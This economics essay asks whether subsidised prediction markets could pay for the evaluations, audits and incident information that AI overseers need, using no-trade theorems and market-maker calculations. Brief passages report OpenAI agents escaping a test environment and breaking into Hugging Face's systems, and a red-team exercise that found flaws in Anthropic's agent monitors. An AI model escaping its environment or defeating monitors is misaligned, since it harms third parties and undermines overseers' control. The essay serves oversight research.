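# Can Markets Pay for the Information Needed to Oversee AI Systems?

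## What overseers need to know and how a market would pay for it

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether some event will happen. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have experimented with small internal prediction markets. By 2026, traders on the two large public exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, were trading billions of dollars a month, mostly on sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026).

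Several writers have proposed such markets as a source of information about AI. Overseers could use this information to decide whether an AI system may be trained, released or kept in use. An overseer might be a developer's safety team, a regulator, an auditor or an insurer. Many of the facts they need are expensive to find. The hope is that a trader who pays to find one can earn the money back by trading before everyone else knows. Whether this works depends largely on where the trader's profit comes from.

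### The decisions and the facts behind them

In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR points out that developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI defend the release of a new model partly by putting an upper bound on its risk. A regulator with the power to license models could do more than approve or reject them. It could also ask for more tests, attach conditions such as closer monitoring, or block deployment until the developer meets some standard, as Chan mentions in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. Auditors also have a growing role in law. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to outside evaluation, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded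 Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

These decisions depend on how the model does in an evaluation (a test of what it can or will do), on whether it will cause an incident, such as breaking into another company's computers, and on how much harm it will do once people use it.

### Why the facts are expensive

Computing is the easiest cost to quantify. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, puts the cost of running nine models once through nine benchmarks at about $40,000. Running one agent once through PaperBench, which requires it to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. A single run is weak evidence. On another benchmark, performance fell from 60% on one try to 25% when success had to be consistent over eight tries. Running the nine-model comparison eight times would cost about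 $320,000.

Expert time can cost even more. The METR researcher estimates that having two human specialists attempt each of 50 new test tasks, at 32 hours a task, would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars. But paying less may skew who takes part, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) believe happened when METR cut software developers' pay in one experiment from $150 to $50 an hour (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

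Access is harder to buy because developers largely decide who gets it. An outside evaluator often gets only what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, which means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activations, and a thorough audit may also need source code, training data and the developer's own test results. In March 2026 Anthropic let one METR employee spend three weeks attacking the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first assessment of its kind.

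The second followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how narrow that inquiry was. Three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Even when a developer grants more access, it may not let the findings be published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic granted a high level of access but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

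Goyal and colleagues also tested how far money can substitute for access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model's internals it could see. Extra queries and computing helped more than extra access when the auditors had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. But access was decisive when they had to catch a developer passing off a model's response to one input as its response to another. These were simulations on small classifiers, but they suggest that traders outside the company could answer some questions by spending money on queries and computing, and would struggle with others however much they spent.

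### Dispersed information and costly information

The classic case for prediction markets starts from a different problem. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine knowledge that many people hold in small, local pieces and that no central planner could collect. Before a software release deadline, for example, one engineer may know that a component is late, another that the testers have found nothing wrong, and a manager that the budget is about to run out. The information already exists, and a market gives each of them a reason to trade on their piece of it. Prediction markets have a good record on this kind of problem. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a long-run study by Berg and colleagues in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, an exchange for bets on elections, beat the polls in the large majority of comparisons made more than 100 days ahead.

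Costly information is information that nobody has until someone spends money or effort to produce it. If no one has tested a model for a flaw, traders who pool everything they know can still only guess whether the flaw exists. A market improves on those guesses only if the prospect of profit leads someone to run the test.

Sources disagree about whether a market would pay people to find new information. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an essay in the economics newsletter Empiricrafting, says that markets both gather scattered information and pay people to acquire more. The Asterisk essay, whose author built Google's current internal market, is less hopeful. It finds that public markets help people monitor risks already in the news but sees no sign that they detect new ones, because a story has to be large before it attracts enough traders. Some of the theory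 does not address the question. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) assumes that traders hold their evidence from the start, and says in a footnote that the effort of acquiring it is outside the model.

The same fact can move from one category to the other. Before anyone has run a test, trading can't reveal the result. Once a developer's staff have run it, only a few people know the result, which is much closer to Hayek's problem.

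### Contracts, prices and traders

A contract might pay $1 if an independent laboratory reports a certain flaw in a model by 30 June. Resolution means deciding, by a stated rule and source, whether that happened and who gets the money. On many exchanges, traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and the exchange lists these offers in an order book. If the best offer to buy is 18 cents and the best offer to sell is 22, observers usually take the midpoint, 20 cents, as a probability of 20%. A trader who thinks such a report is 35% likely can buy at 22 cents and expect to gain 13 cents a contract. Once that trader has bought everything on offer at 22, the next seller may want 25, so the buying pushes the price up towards 35.

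A contract's price only approximates the probability that it will pay out. People who buy a contract as insurance may pay more than the odds justify. A long wait for the payout also lowers the price, unless the exchange pays interest. If savings earn 4% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in two years is worth only about 92 cents today.

Nobody can trade through an order book when it has no offers. An automated market maker is a program that avoids this problem by always quoting a price and taking the other side of every trade. It raises the price after each purchase and lowers it after each sale. Traders with better information than the current price reflects will, on average, win money from the program, and a sponsor covers the loss. A sponsor is anyone who puts money into a market to learn from its price and expects to lose that money.

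An informed trader knows something about the event that the price does not yet reflect. The trader could be an outsider who has paid for tests or an employee who has seen the results. Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, *Mantic Monday*, observes that insider trading is bad for the other traders but good for people who only want the information. A noise trader trades for fun, for insurance or by mistake, and on average loses to informed traders. Without a sponsor, traders can win money only from one another, so informed traders earn what noise traders lose. A thin market has so little money on offer that a small trade moves the price and good information earns little.

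### Three sample contracts

Empiricrafting sets four conditions for a workable contract: anyone can check the outcome, the data used to determine it will keep appearing in the same form, no trader can cheaply change the result, and enough people want to trade. Some of the facts that overseers need meet these conditions better than others.

A contract on an evaluation result might pay $1 if METR reports a time horizon above 40 hours for a developer's next flagship model within three months of release. (A time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time.) METR publishes evaluations of this sort, for instance in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, so the contract would resolve within months and on a published number. That number can be very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic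 model from early 2026, METR's estimate was 12 hours but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours, so the contract would have to specify the central estimate. It would also need a rule in case METR publishes nothing. Somebody would still have to pay for the evaluation, and the market could at most provide an earlier estimate of its result.

An incident contract might pay $1 if a developer has a "critical safety incident", as California's law SB 53 defines the term, during 2027. It would resolve by early 2028, or sooner if the incident happened sooner, provided the facts became public. The definition is fairly clear but narrow, centring on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger the law's reporting duty, so such a contract would have paid nothing to a trader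 who predicted that breach.

Harm after deployment is the hardest to specify in a contract. Empiricrafting argues that a contract on whether AI will have *caused* some loss fails because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. The remedy is to use an official statistic. For example, a contract might pay $1 if the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of the number of customer service representatives for 2028 is at least 20% below its estimate for 2026. That contract would resolve clearly, but not until 2029, and it would pay out on a fall in employment whether or not AI caused it.

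The evaluation contract resolves soonest and with the least ambiguity, but Chan warns that users put a model through far more varied situations than any evaluator does, so a good test result may not carry over to deployment. The harm contract is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it resolves too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### A flaw and a $20,000 investigation

Suppose a developer has a model ready for release, and everyone agrees that there is a 20% chance it has a serious flaw. An investigation costing $20,000, which is half the price of the nine-benchmark comparison or about the price of two PaperBench runs, would establish with certainty whether the flaw is there. Most real investigations are less conclusive. A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't rule that ability out, which is why *What AI evaluations for preventing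 catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluations as establishing lower bounds.

Now add a contract that pays $1 if the flaw is there. It trades at 20 cents, and a public source will resolve it some months after the developer has to decide. Anyone who buys without investigating can expect to break even. A trader who investigates first will find the flaw one time in five, buy at 20 cents and gain 80 cents a contract. Four times in five there will be no flaw, and the trader will sell contracts at 20 cents, promising to pay $1 if the flaw turns up, and keep the 20 cents. The average gain per contract is

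0.2 × $0.80 + 0.8 × $0.20 = $0.32.

At that rate, a trader would need 62,500 contracts to earn back the $20,000 on average, assuming the price stays at 20 cents throughout. After paying for the investigation, the trader would be $30,000 ahead if the flaw is there and $7,500 behind if it isn't, which is more likely.

Proposals differ on where the trader's money would come from and on who would trade. Empiricrafting proposes that AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropists sponsor public markets. Hossain and colleagues propose a market that buys evidence as well as taking bets, and their main example is comparisons between AI models. In "AI safety via market making", AI models replace human traders, and a human's judgement replaces an outside event. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) generalises this idea.

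Each of these proposals has to explain who would pay for the investigation and what an overseer could learn from the price. The money would come either from other traders, who would have to take the losing side of 62,500 contracts, or from a sponsor, who could have hired the investigator directly. An overseer would also have trouble interpreting the price, since a contract may still be trading at 20 cents only because nobody has investigated.

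## Theory: why an informed trader may find nobody to trade with

A trader who pays $20,000 to look for the flaw has to find people willing to take the other side of 62,500 contracts. Theory suggests that nobody will. If everyone in a market is careful and trades only to make money, they will be wary of any offer to trade, because the person making it probably knows something they don't.

### Agreeing to disagree

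The argument begins with a theorem from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). Two people have the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each then learns something private and arrives at a new probability for some event. Aumann proved that if these new probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

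Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by thinking every bias equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, but they will reach the same number if they keep announcing their revised probabilities.

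Agreeing to a trade also reveals something about what a person believes. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, used this to prove a result about markets. They assume that:

- traders have already shared their risks as well as they can, so nobody needs the contract as insurance;
- traders agree on how to interpret evidence, which they will if they have the same prior;
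- nobody enjoys risk for its own sake;
- it is common knowledge that everyone involved finds the trade acceptable, as it would be among rational traders who know one another to be rational.

Private information then gives nobody a reason to trade. At most, traders may accept a deal that leaves them all indifferent, but they won't if they dislike risk even slightly. The result holds for order books, auctions and private haggling.

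Milgrom and Stokey show how the reasoning works with an even-money bet of $1 between two people, here called Ann and Bob. Ann wins if some event happens and Bob wins if it doesn't. The odds depend on a test with five possible results:

| Test result | Chance of this result and the event happening | Chance of this result and the event not happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
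| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann learns only whether the result is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Bob learns only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the result is 3. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, and Bob knows it is 2 or 3, which gives each of them a 2/3 chance of winning. If they reason no further, both accept.

But Bob would refuse if he saw a 1, because the event would then probably happen. So if Ann saw "1 or 2" and Bob accepted, the result would have to be 2, and Ann's chance of winning would be only 25%. She should therefore refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5", because Ann would refuse at 5 and his chance of winning at 4 is only 25%. Both would still accept only at 3, where the odds are even. Neither can expect to gain there, so even a slight dislike of risk would make both decline.

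### The refused bet on the flaw

The flaw contract is a simpler case. Suppose the investigator offers to buy at 20 cents. A seller who accepts will gain 20 cents per contract if there is no flaw and lose 80 cents if there is one, which is fair if the chance of a flaw is 20%. But only someone who has found the flaw would have a reason to make this offer. Someone who hadn't investigated would expect only to break even, and someone who had investigated and found nothing would want to sell. The seller should therefore expect to lose 80 cents on every contract.

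If the seller asks for 90 cents instead, the loss only falls to 10 cents, because the investigator will still buy only if the flaw is there. The seller can avoid a loss only by asking for $1, which leaves the investigator no gain. If the investigator finds no flaw and offers to sell, the price falls to zero for the same reason.

The price can still move when nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey prove that there is always a no-trade equilibrium in which prices adjust to reflect everything traders know. An overseer watching the price would then learn about the flaw for free, and the investigator would have lost $20,000. Anyone who foresees this won't investigate, so the price will stay at 20 cents. Milgrom and Stokey end their paper by asking why traders would gather information at all if they can't profit from it.

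Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, reaches the same conclusion by adding up the gains. In a purely speculative market, whatever one trader wins another loses, so the gains sum to zero. No rational trader accepts a bet with an expected loss, and if nobody expects a loss, nobody can expect a gain. Tirole then asks which assumptions would have to fail for people to speculate. Some traders might love risk, start from different priors, buy or sell whatever the price, or want the contract as insurance.

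### Why the price has to leave something out

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) studies a market where some people trade whatever the price. The return on a risky asset is u = θ + ε. Any trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which pushes up the price, so the others can learn something about θ for free by watching the price. They can't learn θ exactly, because the amount of the asset for sale also varies at random, and a high price may reflect a high θ or a small supply.

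Without the random supply, the price reveals θ completely, and each trader who paid for information could have done just as well by watching the price. So everyone stops paying. But then the price reveals nothing, and as long as c is not too high, someone would gain by paying again, so the market has no equilibrium.

When supply does vary, the market settles at the point where paying and not paying are equally attractive:

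e^(ac) × √( Var(u | θ) / Var(u | price) ) = 1

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk. Var(u | θ) is the uncertainty about the return that remains for a trader who has paid for the information, and Var(u | price) is what remains for a trader who only watches the price. The condition means that the price-watcher's standard deviation must be e^(ac) times that of the trader who paid. If a × c is 0.1, it must be about 10.5% larger. This factor is above 1 whenever information costs anything, so the price can't reveal all of the information, and it reveals less as the cost rises.

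In this model, more random trading makes information more profitable, so more traders pay for it. Grossman and Stiglitz find that the extra informed trading exactly offsets the extra noise, so the price is as informative as before. This may not hold in a market with few noise traders, because the model treats traders as so numerous that the share who pay can shrink smoothly towards zero. With a $20,000 investigation, at least one person has to pay for the whole thing.

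Without a sponsor, informed traders in the flaw contract share whatever noise traders lose. If noise traders would lose $5,000 in all, an investigator who captured all of it would still lose $15,000 after covering the $20,000 cost of investigating, so nobody investigates. If they would lose $30,000, a single investigator could make $10,000, but two working separately would take in $15,000 each and both lose $5,000. Anyone considering an investigation therefore has to worry that someone else is investigating too.

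Listing more contracts could weaken the incentive to gather information. Grossman and Stiglitz imagine adding a second security that pays 1 if the asset's return is above average and 0 if it is below, much like a prediction-market contract. Under weak assumptions, traders could then compare the two prices and work out θ exactly, leaving no profit for anyone who had paid to learn it. An overseer who listed five related contracts on the same model might run into this problem unless each contract attracted its own noise traders.

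### Noise traders

For a long time noise traders were mainly a modelling device, and *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes them as agents whose existence theorists have hypothesised. They now exist in large numbers, at least on the big exchanges. Ordinary users of Kalshi lost more than half a billion dollars between its launch in July 2021 and May 2026, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars*. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. These winners tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, so part of their profit may come from skilful pricing and speed rather than investigation.

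Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, study markets closer to the flaw contract. They compare "single-name" markets on Kalshi, where people bet on what a particular person or company will do, with broader ones, and find stronger signs of informed trading in the single-name markets. The people quoting prices there still earn twice as much per contract as in the broader markets, because other traders are too keen to bet on "yes" and lose enough to cover what the informed traders take. Edelstein (2026), in *Study's Finding*, reports that about 61% of purchases in single-name markets are bets on "yes", though "yes" comes true in only about 32% of cases.

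A contract on one developer's model would be a single-name market, so it might attract the same eager buyers. But traders could profit from those buyers without investigating the model. Suppose the buyers push the price of the flaw contract up to 30 cents. Anyone who knows that the chance of a flaw is 20% can sell to them and expect to gain 10 cents a contract. An investigator would also know not to sell in the one case in five where the flaw exists, which avoids a loss of 70 cents. That adds 0.2 × $0.70 = $0.14 a contract, so the investigation would pay for itself only after about 143,000 contracts. The contract needs people who are wrong about whether this particular model has the flaw, not just people who bet too much on "yes" in general.

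### Savers, gamblers and sharps

In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish consider whether noise traders would turn up at all. They divide traders into three groups. Savers want their wealth to grow. They buy shares because companies use the money to produce something, whereas in a prediction market the losers pay the winners and the exchange takes a fee. Gamblers want excitement, which mostly means a quick result on something they already follow. Sharps want to profit from better analysis, so they go where they can win money from savers and gamblers. In a market without those two groups, sharps could trade only with one another, and each would have reason to fear that the other side knew more. Whitaker and Mazlish describe the no-trade theorem as the limit that such a market approaches.

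The essay's betting figures mostly concern gamblers. In late March 2024, people had bet £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, and £227,421 on a match under way at a minor tournament in Naples. Even on the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the trading before the vote happened in the final week. Americans bet over $330 billion on sport in 2023, but only ten contracts on Kalshi had attracted more than $100,000 when the essay came out. In markets that small, an informed trader who believes a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents may be able to buy only $100 worth before the price reaches 60 cents.

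Prediction markets have grown dramatically, although Whitaker and Mazlish concluded that they would not, even if every legal obstacle disappeared. Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026, according to Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center. Sport accounted for most of the increase from $26 billion in May. Looking back at the essay in 2026, the commentator Richard Hanania notes that trading on other subjects has also risen a great deal, but he thinks Whitaker and Mazlish were right about slow, esoteric questions. In his view, they missed that exchanges could list an endless supply of questions that resolve quickly, and that many people would enjoy betting on them. A reader replied that Kalshi, and sometimes Polymarket, now pays interest on money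 tied up in some contracts, which makes a long wait less costly.

Noise traders supply plenty of money, and the exchanges already exist. But an investigator trading a contract on a safety test can win only what other people lose on that contract, not what they lose on football. Election trading illustrates how unevenly the money is spread. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that from July 2024 on, traders on the two exchanges put about $8 billion into that year's presidential race and $4.4 million into all its governors' races together. Some of the growth has since reached less famous contests, with governors' races drawing $638 million in 2026, although far more states were electing a governor that year.

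*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) has evidence on prices in markets that attract little money. Six days before the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 seats in the House of Representatives. They drew under $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had an error score of 0.192 on these seats, compared with 0.241 for Kalshi's prices, and a trader who traded on the site's forecasts would have made money. Twenty-four contracts open for less than a week are a small sample, but their prices did not fully reflect a forecast that was free to read. Contracts of that size therefore probably would not pay for a $20,000 investigation.

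A contract on whether an independent laboratory will report a certain flaw has little to attract gamblers, because it may take months to resolve and few people have a favourite outcome. Astral Codex Ten lists whether AI will be misaligned among the important questions that markets neglect because they are slow, conditional or hard to resolve and sports bets pay so well. The blog post *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* observes that casual bettors don't study the odds, presumably because they trust professionals to keep them fair. They can't rely on that when a contract is new and no professional has looked at it yet.

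Incidents are more dramatic, so a contract on whether a well-known company's AI will cause one by the end of the month might attract more gamblers. But a contract that resolves within weeks leaves little time for anyone to investigate.

### Hedgers

A hedger buys a contract that pays out when something else goes badly, and may accept a small average loss for that protection. Whitaker and Mazlish accept that hedging is why professionals trade with one another in options and foreign exchange, where gains and losses also cancel out. They doubt that hedging would help prediction markets much. Firms usually want protection against a financial result, such as a fall in share prices, and have little use for a separate contract on each event that might cause it.

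*Response to "Why prediction markets aren't popular"* (2024), a post on the blog My Awesome Newsletter, objects that by the essay's reasoning, weather derivatives and contracts on the VIX (an index of how much traders expect US share prices to swing) should have failed. Both are zero-sum, and the blogger sees only sharps trading them. Yet both trade heavily, although VIX contracts took five or six years to catch on.

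The reply seems wrong to describe these markets as informed traders trading only with each other. Farmers lose money in a drought and investment funds lose money in a crash, so both have a reason to buy protection, an exception the essay already allows for. But the reply helps explain how such markets begin. The US Department of Agriculture created rainfall insurance for farmers, along with the rainfall measurements that determine the payouts. The contracts also don't need an exchange, since a broker can collect quotes from several firms.

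Incident contracts have the best chance of attracting hedgers. A company that runs its customer service on one developer's model would lose money if an incident forced the developer to withdraw it, and an insurer might want to pass on part of the risk. Both would need a contract that pays out when they suffer a loss, so California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident would be a poor basis for one.

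It is harder to see who would hedge an evaluation result. The developer is the most exposed, because a bad result may delay a release. But its staff usually know more about the model than anyone they could trade with, so a sensible counterparty would refuse, expecting to lose to a better-informed trader.

### Traders who disagree

Aumann was uneasy about the assumption of a common prior. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, and suggested that they may suspect each other of bias. People disagree about AI too, and this might give an informed trader someone to trade with. If one trader is sure that a model is safe and another is sure that it is dangerous, they will bet against each other.

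For the investigator to profit, traders must disagree about what the evidence means as well as about the chance of a flaw. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem already allows for different estimates of that chance. Someone who puts it at 10% and someone who puts it at 30% can trade once on the difference, but if they agree about what a test result would mean, a private result gives them no reason to trade again. Disagreement about evidence is common. One trader might take a failed test as a sign that an incident is likely, while another might think the evaluators had set up an artificial situation. This would help contracts on incidents or later harm, but it would do little for a contract on the test result itself, because anyone who knows the result knows what the contract will pay.

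*No trade under verifiable information* (Galanis, 2025) shows that traders can't always openly agree to disagree about a contract's price, even if their priors differ. They can't if it is common knowledge that one of them would be certain of the contract's value whenever that value was at its highest, or whenever it was at its lowest. In one of the paper's examples, an oil well's value is uncertain, but an expert with access can tell if there is no oil. The flaw contract pays either $1 or nothing, and the $20,000 investigation establishes which. Once everyone knows that one of the traders has paid for the investigation, the others should stop trading. This is less likely on an anonymous exchange, where people may not know that anyone has investigated.

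By contrast, investors do buy catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return unless, for example, a hurricane of a certain size strikes, in which case investors lose their money. Galanis argues that they are willing to buy because everyone knows that no scientist can be certain such a hurricane is coming. A contract on future AI incidents is in much the same position until an incident happens and the developer's staff know about it before the public does. An evaluation contract has this problem as soon as someone runs the test, because that person can know the result before other traders do.

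### Owners who can act on what they learn

These results all assume that an asset pays the same whoever owns it. *Information-based trade* (Bond and Eraslan, 2007) drops that assumption and finds that two fully rational people can both gain from a trade, even without noise traders or hedgers.

In their example, the owner of an asset has to choose between two actions, A and B. The right choice depends on a state of the world that nobody can see, which is equally likely to be a or b. Action A makes the asset worth 2 in state a, action B makes it worth 1 in state b, and the wrong action makes it worth nothing. The owner and a possible buyer each have a private signal of the state that is right three times in four. The buyer offers 0.8 for the asset.

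An owner whose signal points to a expects 1.5 from keeping the asset and refuses to sell. An owner whose signal points to b expects only 0.75 and sells. The buyer can infer from the sale that the owner's signal pointed to b. If the buyer's own signal points to a, the states are equally likely again, and choosing A is worth 1 on average. If it also points to b, that state is 90% likely, and choosing B is worth 0.9. Both are more than 0.8. The trade reveals information that leads to a better decision, and the buyer and the owner share the benefit.

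This could apply to a stake in an AI company, or to the right to deploy a model, where the owner can still decide to delay a release or add safeguards. It doesn't apply to the flaw contract, because its holder can't change what it pays. But the overseer has a decision to make, and an informed price would improve it. Bond and Eraslan cite a related paper by Tetlock and Hahn, which shows that a decision-maker would willingly run a market at a loss to get such a price. An overseer who did this would be a sponsor, replacing the missing noise traders, and an investigator could earn no more than the sponsor was prepared to lose.

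## Theory: what a subsidised market pays for a finding

If a sponsor runs an automated market maker, an investigator no longer has to find someone willing to lose money. The sponsor must still decide how much to risk. For the most widely studied kind of market maker, a short calculation gives the amount that would pay for a particular investigation.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The rule comes from Robin Hanson, an economist, and Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out its main properties. In the flaw market, the program would sell two contracts: one pays $1 if the flaw is there and the other pays $1 if it isn't. Let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers sold so far. The program keeps track of the cost function

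C(q₁, q₂) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and b, the liquidity parameter, is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. A buyer pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The current price of a "flaw" contract is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The two prices always add up to $1, so we can read them as probabilities. To open the market at 20 cents, the sponsor starts the program as if it had already sold some "no flaw" contracts.

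A larger b makes the price harder to move. If b is $40,000, buying 1,000 "flaw" contracts costs $202 and raises the price from 20 to 20.4 cents. If b is $4,000, the same purchase costs $221 and raises the price to 24.3 cents.

Roughgarden (2016), in *Prediction Markets*, a set of lecture notes, shows that buying and selling in this way amounts to being rewarded for improving a forecast. A trader who moves the price from p to p′ and waits for resolution gains

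- b × ln(p′/p) if the flaw is there;
- b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it isn't.

One of these is always negative, so a trader who moves the price the wrong way loses money. When several people trade, the prices in between cancel out of the sponsor's total cost. Moving the price from 20 cents to 50 and then from 50 to 90 costs the sponsor as much as a single move from 20 to 90.

The sponsor's loss therefore depends only on the opening price, the final price and the outcome, and has a limit. In a market that opens at $0.20, the sponsor loses most if traders push the price almost to $1 and the flaw turns out to exist. The loss then approaches b × ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6 times b.

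Hanson notes that sponsors minimise their expected loss by opening the market at their own estimate. Suppose b is $40,000 and the sponsor opens at 50% when everyone knows the chance is 20%. The first trader to correct the price can expect to make about $7,700 without investigating anything.

### Profit as a measure of information

Suppose an investigation changes someone's probability of a flaw from p, the current price, to r. That person's most profitable trade moves the price to r, and the expected profit is

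b × [r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

The expression in square brackets measures how far the new belief is from the price. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (Dudík, Frongillo and Wortman Vaughan, 2014) proves that a trader's highest expected profit equals a distance of this kind for a broad family of market makers.

Before paying for the investigation, the investigator doesn't know what r will be and has to average over the possible results. Weighted by their chances, the possible values of r average out to p. The expected profit then simplifies to

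b × [H(p) − average H(r)], where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the answer is certain and at its highest, about 0.69, when the chance is 50%. The expression in square brackets is now the mutual information between the investigation's result and the outcome, which means the amount by which the investigation reduces uncertainty on average. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, prove the general result: a trader can expect to earn the information that the trade adds to whatever earlier traders have already put into the price. (They set b to 1.)

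An investigation therefore pays only if b times its information exceeds its cost.

The guarantee depends on the automated market maker. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't carry over to Kalshi and Polymarket, which use order books. There a trader's profit depends on the offers other people have posted, and a forecaster who is more accurate than the price can still lose money by betting the wrong amounts. The paper derives a betting strategy that makes money on average whenever the forecast scores better than the price, but only if the market is liquid enough, so it may not work in a thin market.

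### A conclusive investigation

At a price of 20%, entropy is about 0.50. An investigation that settles the question removes all of it, so the investigator can expect to earn about half of b. If the investigation costs $20,000, b has to be about $40,000 for the investigator to break even.

With b at that level, the investigator collects about $64,400 if the model has the flaw and about $8,900 if it doesn't. After subtracting the $20,000 cost of the investigation, the investigator gains $44,400 one time in five and loses $11,100 the other four times. An investigator who finds no flaw will still trade, because the $20,000 is already spent and trading recovers about $8,900 of it. So the price does fall when the model is safe. But anyone who makes a living from these investigations has to survive long runs of losses. The chance that five models in a row have no flaw is about one in three, and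 that would cost the investigator $55,500.

The rarer the flaw, the more lopsided the rewards become:

| Chance of a flaw | b needed | Investigator collects if there is a flaw | Investigator collects if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $29,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $64,400 | $8,900 |
| 5% | $101,000 | $302,000 | $5,200 |
| 1% | $357,000 | $1.64 million | $3,600 |
| 0.1% | $2.5 million | $17.5 million | $2,500 |

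In every row the sponsor pays the investigator $20,000 on average. But the sponsor must also be able to cover its worst possible loss, shown in the third column. At 1%, the sponsor needs $1.64 million available to fund a $20,000 investigation, and in 99 cases out of 100 the investigator loses about $16,400. Many of the harms that overseers worry about most are at least this unlikely for any one model, so they are the hardest to investigate through this kind of market.

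### A test that makes mistakes

Suppose the $20,000 buys a less reliable test, which detects 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm for 10% of models that have none. A positive result raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 67%, and a negative result lowers it to about 5%. The test removes only 0.19 of the 0.50 units of uncertainty on average, so b has to rise to about $105,000.

The investigator can now lose money on the trade itself:

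| Test result | Truth | Chance | Trading profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Flaw | 16% | +$126,000 |
| Positive | No flaw | 8% | −$92,000 |
| Negative | No flaw | 72% | +$18,000 |
| Negative | Flaw | 4% | −$140,000 |

These figures leave out the $20,000 cost of the test. With that included, the investigator makes a profit only 16% of the time, even though the test is right 88% of the time.

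### Who can afford to investigate

An investigator also needs money to trade with. In the original example, with b at $40,000, an investigator who found the flaw would have to spend about $175,000 on contracts to move the price from 20 cents to 99, and would get nothing back until resolution. Stopping at 90 cents would take $83,000 and still earn $60,200. If there is no flaw, moving the price down to 1 cent would tie up about $120,000 to earn $8,500. An investigator with only $10,000 left after paying for the investigation could expect to make just $6,800 from trading, so the investigation would not be worthwhile.

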